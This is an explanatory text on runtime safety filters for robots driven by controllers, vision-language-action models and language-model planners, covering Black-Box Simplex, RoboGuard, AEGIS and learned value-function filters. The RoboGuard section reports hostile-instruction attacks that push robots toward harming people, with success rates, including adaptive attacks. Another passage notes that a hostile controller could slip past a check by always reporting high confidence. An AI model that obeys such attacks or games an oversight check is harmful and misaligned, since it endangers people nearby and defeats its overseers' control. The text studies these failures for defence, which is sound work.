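With a known state and an accurate model, a correct decision module in Black-Box Simplex never passes an unsafe proposal, so $\alpha$ is zero and $1-(1-\alpha)^k$ is zero for every $k$. The commands the module would accept form a safe set, though the module never lists them. The untrusted backup supplies the plans, so a bad backup can make this set smaller, but it can't add an unsafe command.

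Wan and colleagues treat the original Simplex design as a special case with one proposal per step, a known state and an exact switching rule. The bound then reduces to $\eta$. The argument still holds if sensor errors have firm limits, provided the module accepts a plan only if it is safe in every state consistent with the measurement. Retries then add only computing time.

A deterministic check can still be wrong. The heading test for the robots on the circle always gives the same answer for the same plan, but it misses collisions between robots in parallel lanes. A controller that proposes one plan per cycle may never produce this case, whereas one that searches through thousands might find it. Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction for software. A language model can retry any number of times against a proof checker, which accepts no false proofs, but ordinary unit tests miss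 some bugs, so each retry can produce a wrong program that passes.

### What the guarantee requires of the rest of the system

The controller must reach the actuators only through the decision module. If it bypasses the module with probability $p$, the risk is at least $p$ times the rate at which it then sends unsafe commands, and nothing limits that rate. The F-16 pilot's authority to cancel a recovery is such a bypass. The theorem also assumes a single decision module, so a system with several modules on separate channels would need a new probability calculation.

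The module must not relax its check when the controller reports high confidence. A faulty or hostile controller could then evade the check by always reporting high confidence. Confidence is harmless if it only affects which action the controller proposes. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes robots that use a measure of confidence to choose among their own sampled movements. A decision module could allow this and then check the chosen movement as usual.

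The fallback needs its own safety argument, because the theorem adds the fallback's risk, $\eta$, to the total without bounding it. The original Simplex design uses a verified controller as the fallback. Black-Box Simplex uses the stored plan, which needs no separate proof when the state is known, because the module checked the plan before storing it. When the state is estimated statistically, the stored plan is only as reliable as the estimate the module used to check it.

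### What poor sensors make impossible

Suppose the road ahead is either dry or icy, and holding the present speed is safe only on a dry road. A sensor reports "dry" on 25 per cent of dry roads and, wrongly, on 5 per cent of icy ones. Otherwise its result is inconclusive. A module that holds the speed only when the sensor reports "dry" does so on 5 per cent of icy roads, but it also slows the car on 75 per cent of dry ones.

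Wan and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can do better with such a sensor. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the module can observe. For the road sensor, $\delta = 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.2$. Let $\alpha$ be the risk the module may take on ice, and $\beta$ the chance that it refuses the useful action on a dry road. Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

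The proof starts from the requirement that the module admit the action on ice with probability at most $\alpha$. The module's decision depends only on its observations, so its probability of admitting the action can differ by at most $\delta$ between the two roads. It therefore admits the action on a dry road with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$, which gives $1 - \beta \le \alpha + \delta$. If $\delta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it admits the useful action on a dry road at most 25 per cent of the time.

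If the observations can't distinguish the states at all, $\delta$ is zero and every gain in usefulness reduces safety by the same amount. Mootz and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's own summary of the images refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore refused 81 per cent of the safe actions and accepted 19 per cent of the unsafe ones, so its two error rates add up to 100 per cent.

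The camera images showed the block, but the planner's network had discarded that information. A separate network, trained only to predict safety, received the same images, and its filter made the right decision in both scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs. An engineer should therefore check how the software uses data from the existing sensors before buying better ones.

More observations can also help. Suppose a sensor's average reading differs between two states by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. For independent normal errors, Wan and colleagues show that $\delta$ after $n$ readings is at most $0.05\sqrt{n}$. To keep both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 5 per cent, $\delta$ must reach 0.9, which takes at least 324 readings. If the readings don't differ between the states, no number of them is enough.

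A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), shows that being able to tell two particular states apart isn't always enough to certify an action. Suppose an action is safe only if the sum of two quantities stays below a limit, and the sensors measure only one of them. The module can distinguish states that differ in the measured quantity, but it can never certify the action without an outside bound on the other.

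Wan and colleagues name three ways to deal with states that the module can't tell apart:

- **Rule out the dangerous state in advance.** An operator could, for example, allow the car to drive only on heated roads. The argument that these roads never freeze then becomes part of the advance safety case, and its risk counts towards $\eta$.
- **Use only actions that are safe in both states.** The car drives slowly enough for ice, whether or not there is any. The automated cars that slow down for a cyclist who might be behind a parked van follow the same principle.
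- **Hand over to the fallback.** This is what remains if no action is safe in both states. The fallback must itself work on ice.

These are the only options if the designer insists on safety in every state that the module can't exclude. The designer could instead accept a larger risk. With the same $\delta$ of 0.2, raising $\alpha$ from 5 to 20 per cent would let the module admit the useful action up to 40 per cent of the time.

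## Robots run by vision-language-action models and language-model planners

When a robot works in a home, many hazards depend on what an object is as well as where it is. Two kinds of large neural network now control such robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs motor commands. One of these models, π0.5, plans half a second of motion at a time. In the tests in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), the robot carries out half of that motion before the model plans again. A language-model planner works at a higher level, listing skills such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the mug" for other programs to carry out.

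Vision-language-action models and language-model planners are both opaque in practice. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, mentions a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, about 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Nobody can expect to verify a model that large by analyzing its internals with the tools described earlier.

### What a geometric check can test

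Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a mug of tea from the kitchen counter to the sofa. A geometric check can test anything that follows from positions, speeds and forces. It can predict whether the robot's forearm will hit a vase beside the mug and whether the robot can stop before it reaches the sofa. It can also limit the contact force and the mug's tilt. Bolla's tests, for example, count an episode as unsafe if another object moves more than 5 millimetres, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons or a carried object tilts too far.

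The same check cannot determine whether this is the right mug, whether the tea is hot or whether the person on the sofa is a toddler. The arm can follow an identical path with cold or boiling tea, so no calculation based on the path alone can distinguish the two. Better cameras help only to a degree, because an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

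A filter can often use geometry to enforce a safety rule once it has the relevant facts about the objects involved. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes a filter that limits how fast the gripper may turn while it holds a cup of water over books, but not while it holds a dry sponge. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) can calculate whether an object would touch two battery terminals at once, but something else has to establish that the object conducts electricity. In a home, that information usually comes from another neural network.

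### RoboGuard: checking a plan against written rules

A planner's output is easier to check than motor commands because it is a short list of named actions. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed RoboGuard to check such lists. The designer writes general rules in plain language. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in three steps:

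1. A separate language model reads the rules, a description of the robot's skills and the robot's current map of places and objects. It translates the rules into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
2. A program turns these constraints into a finite-state machine and runs the planned actions through it one by one.
3. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one derived from the constraints alone.

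For the tea errand, suppose the map shows broken glass in the hall. The language model should then write the constraint

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(hall)},$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". A plan that goes to the kitchen, picks up the mug and then enters the hall puts the machine into a rejecting state at the third action. No later action can undo this, so the plan fails.

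Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover GPT-4o, the language model that writes the constraints. If GPT-4o overlooks the glass, the machine approves the route through the hall without contradicting the theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in their tests to missing or wrong constraints. Some cases, for example, required GPT-4o to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon.

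The tests used hostile instructions meant to make a robot cause harm, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit. Each type of attack had 210 simulated trials. Under the most effective attack, 92.3 per cent of attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. When attackers could adapt their instructions to RoboGuard, they succeeded in between 2.5 and 5.2 per cent of attempts, most often when they could see its internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks, but only ten were tested.

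On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attempts of a kind that had always succeeded without it. With so few trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

In one set of simulated buildings, 4.3 per cent of attacks succeeded when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8 per cent when it wrote them directly, although the theorem applies equally to both versions.

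### AEGIS: filtering motor commands

A language model is too slow to examine every motor command. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts RoboGuard's slow reasoning with the fast geometric check in AEGIS, a filter based on a control barrier function. Hu, Liu and colleagues built AEGIS to sit between π0.5 and a robot arm (*VLSA*, 2025).

AEGIS first identifies what the arm must avoid. GLM-4.5V, a model that processes images and text, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. The object detector GroundingDINO locates it in the image. Depth cameras then supply points on the obstacle's surface, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.

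From then on, the filter needs only geometry. If $h$ is the gap between the two ellipsoids, AEGIS changes each command as little as possible so that

$$\dot{h} \ge -10h.$$

The gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when the gap is 2 centimetres, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond on a powerful graphics processor.

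Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids enclose the real objects. The proof therefore does not cover the learned models GLM-4.5V and GroundingDINO. It holds for any command π0.5 outputs.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects near the target or in the arm's way. When the arm could both move and rotate the gripper, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1 per cent of episodes on its own and 68.9 per cent with AEGIS. Nearly a third of episodes with AEGIS still ended in a collision, despite the theorem. They attribute most of these collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles and to ellipsoids that were too small. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which could also remove the handle of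 a pan. Some collisions involved parts of the arm that AEGIS did not guard.

The filter also affects what the policy does next. Overall task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the arm no longer knocked objects into its own path, but success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, where π0.5 behaves erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training on more varied demonstrations. The safety theorem doesn't depend on such training, but a robot needs to recover from overrides to be useful.

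*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS by guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracking the obstacle as it moves. In simulations with moving and stationary obstacles, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of episodes. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

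The tracker updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. At the test speed of 5 centimetres per second, the obstacle moves 1.25 centimetres between updates, and the barrier condition contains no term for this motion. Agarwal therefore describes the improvement as an experimental result rather than a guarantee. The fallback is also weak, because the robot carries out the policy's original command if no command satisfies all the constraints. Black-Box Simplex would instead continue with a stored safe plan.

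### Assumptions that no longer hold

Or's review compares the assumptions that different safety methods make about the controller and the information it receives. Several of them can fail for vision-language-action models and language-model planners:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The check can evaluate the proposed command | The policy may output waypoints, program code or an internal code instead of a physical command, and a new version may use another format |
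| The estimated state is reliable | The map may be out of date, or an object may be hidden, so the monitor must also judge the evidence |
| The safe set is known in advance | Permitted actions may depend on the room, the load or the people present |
| A harmless instruction leads to a harmless action | "Move to the target pallet" is a harmless request, but the robot may drive into someone on the way |
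| An acceptable backup can take over | A safe response may require an action that the system doesn't have |

Or's table is a synthesis of other people's work, not a measurement, and he published it under the name of STATE16, a company he heads. Some of the failures are avoidable. AEGIS can evaluate π0.5's commands because they are gripper velocities. An engineer can often choose a policy with this kind of output, or check the motion after another program has translated it into motor commands. Unreliable state estimates are harder to avoid, because every method in the table needs information about the world.

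Under a proposal by Or, a robot should act only if separate checks find that the state is reliable, the action is physically safe and local rules permit it. Separating the checks makes it easier to notice a missing one, but each still needs its own evidence. If the reliability check is itself a neural network, part of the problem remains, because that network also needs to be checked.

### When the plant has no usable equations

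The designs described so far predict motion from an explicit model. For a legged robot that jumps and lands, suitable equations may be unavailable or too complicated to use. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats such a system as a black box, assuming only that a simulator can return the next state for any given state, command and disturbance. Its filter uses a value function instead of equations.

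The car approaching a wall shows what a value function is. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in the present state, in this case the distance to the wall. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur from that state onwards if the best controller faces the worst permitted disturbances. Without disturbances, this is the margin that full braking leaves:

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The car can stay safe exactly when $V \ge 0$.

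For any plant, the smallest future margin is either the present margin or the smallest one that follows. With $w$ for the disturbance, this gives

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

A related function, $Q$, rates a particular command:

$$Q(x,u,w) = \min\big\{g(x),\ V(f(x,u,w))\big\}.$$

The filter doesn't need the equations in $f$ once it has $Q$, because $Q$ already includes their effect. It picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

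$$\min_w Q(x,u,w) \ge \beta(V(x)).$$

Here $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(V)\le V$. It sets how much of the margin must remain after the next step.

If $\beta(V)=V/4$, each step must leave at least a quarter of the margin. In the earlier example of the car 30 metres from the wall, the first command to accelerate reduces the margin from 5 to 2.49 metres, so the filter allows it. The second would leave the car five centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. The original Simplex design would then switch to full braking, but this filter brakes at only about 0.6 metres per second squared, which leaves the required margin of 0.62 metres.

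A robot could satisfy a pure safety condition by never attempting its task, so Oh and colleagues use two value functions. For a four-legged robot that has to jump across a gap, one measures whether the robot can stay safe on the far side indefinitely. The other measures whether it can cross without failing and reach a state from which it can stay safe there.

If both functions are exact, the filter keeps the robot in states from which it can still complete the task, whatever the main controller proposes and whatever permitted disturbance occurs. Once the robot has landed in a state from which it can remain safe, the filter keeps it safe. The theorem covers almost every starting state from which success is possible, provided a certain set of borderline states has zero volume. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will ever jump, so the robot could remain safe without making progress.

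### What remains when the value functions are learned

Nobody can calculate these functions exactly for the jumping robot, which has 36 state variables, so Oh and colleagues train neural networks to approximate them. During training, one network searches for commands that raise the value, while another searches for disturbances that lower it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not automatically extend to these approximations. The filter can accept a dangerous command if the value network overestimates a state's value or the disturbance network fails to find the worst disturbance.

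They compared three learned filters in 1,000 simulated races with model cars and 1,000 simulated jumps:

| What the filter protects | Races without a collision (%) | Overtakes per race | Jumps completed with the robot safe afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 98.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Safety until the target is reached | 56.8 | 3.6 | 63.3 |
| Safety before and after reaching the target | 98.0 | 9.6 | 86.9 |

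The last filter completed far more of the task than the safety-only filter, with a similar collision rate. In the jumping test, a trained adversary pushed the robot with forces of up to 30 newtons, and about 13 per cent of attempts still failed. Some of these failures may have started from states in which no controller could have succeeded, but the results don't distinguish them from failures caused by errors in the learned functions. A real robot also made the jump, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for it.

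Statistical tests could bound the likely error of a learned function, but only for situations like those tested. Even an exact function would describe only the simulator and the disturbances allowed in it. If the real floor is much more slippery than the simulated one, the filter may approve a jump that the robot cannot land. Treating the plant as a black box removes the need for equations, but someone still has to show that the simulator is accurate enough.

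Some filters learn the safety rule as well. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a network estimates whether an action satisfies a constraint given in words. If it predicts a violation, a learned backup takes over. This makes it easy to add a rule such as "keep the cup upright", but neither the network's estimates nor the backup is proven correct.

### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

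Bolla's experiments show why a network that detects danger well may still be a poor filter. In simulation, the filter predicts the result of π0.5's proposed motion. If the motion would break a safety limit, the filter checks 15 alternatives from the same model and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 motions are unsafe, it also considers two short retreats.

When the filter predicted outcomes with an exact copy of the simulator, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent on one set of tasks. This result is a useful upper benchmark, but the setup is not a practical controller. When the first proposal was unsafe, the check took five to eight seconds on the test computer, while the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second.

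Bolla then trained networks to make the same judgement. Given one unsafe and one safe case from anywhere in the data, the best network rated the unsafe one as riskier 86 per cent of the time. But a network that received no information about the proposed motion did equally well, because some situations are more dangerous whatever the robot does. When the networks compared motions in the same situation, they were right only 55 to 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A filter that used such a network could detect danger at the right moment and then choose a replacement motion almost at random. Trying more motions also gives an imperfect check more chances to pass an unsafe one, as with any controller that retries.

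This result may reflect the training data. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe motions, and all came from one policy. The result doesn't show that value functions like those of Oh and colleagues must fail, since those are trained with a different method and applied to different tasks.

Bolla also tested a simpler filter that doesn't compare alternatives and instead tries a retreat whenever the first proposal is unsafe. With exact predictions, its share of safe episodes was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on another. Ranking the policy's own proposals can therefore matter less when the robot has a good backup, such as a retreat, but the robot still has to predict whether the backup is safe.

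Small sensing errors undid much of the benefit. When Bolla added errors with a median of 3.18 millimetres to the positions of objects the robot wasn't touching, the filter lost 70 per cent of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on another. The median error alone also didn't reliably predict the harm. A network that located most objects to within a millimetre caused more harm than artificial errors with a similar median, because it sometimes made much larger mistakes.

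### When the policy and the filter share a fault

A filter meant to catch the policy's mistakes may use the same camera as the policy. If the lens is dirty, both can miss the same obstacle. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that should protect against each other's failures.

Suppose the policy and the filter each miss 2 per cent of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in one case in 2,500. If half of each one's errors come from a fault in their shared camera, both miss it in about one case in 100. The combined system then fails 25 times as often, although neither part has become less accurate.

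Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

of clear floor. If a pallet hides everything beyond 0.8 metres, the robot should slow down or stop. But an outdated map may still show a clear aisle. The planner then proposes to drive on, and a speed check that uses the same map approves. Or calls this a silent failure, because all the software keeps running normally and nothing reports an error.

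RoboGuard has a similar weakness, since its planner and its constraint-writing model read the same map. In one test on the real robot, RoboGuard imposed no constraint to protect a person until the mapping software added that person to the map. The planner and the constraint-writing model also both use GPT-4o. Withholding the user's messages from the constraint-writing model protects it from hostile instructions, but it and the planner may still misjudge the same object.

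AEGIS combines depth measurements from two viewpoints to help estimate an obstacle's shape, but GLM-4.5V identifies the obstacle from a single image. If the obstacle is hidden in that image, AEGIS may never use the view from behind to avoid it.

The shared fault can also lie in the software. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that systems that share data and internal representations can fail together. In the maze experiments by Mootz and colleagues, for example, one filter could not locate the block because it relied on the planner's summary of the images. Separate software can recover information that the policy discards, but it is still limited to what the camera recorded.

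A different type of sensor can reveal some camera faults. *ActFovea* (2026) compares changes in the image with the robot's joint measurements and recent commands. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably out of date. When images were delayed, this method raised task success by 9.8 percentage points. The method would miss a glass bowl that the camera fails to detect, because the rest of the image could still change as expected.

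To detect the glass bowl, the robot needs a sensor that responds to glass, such as an ultrasonic rangefinder or a sensitive contact sensor on the arm. The safety check must also be able to stop the robot based on that sensor alone. If the check also requires the camera to detect the bowl, it can still miss the bowl when the camera does. Allowing either sensor to stop the robot causes more unnecessary stops, because a false alarm from either one interrupts the task.
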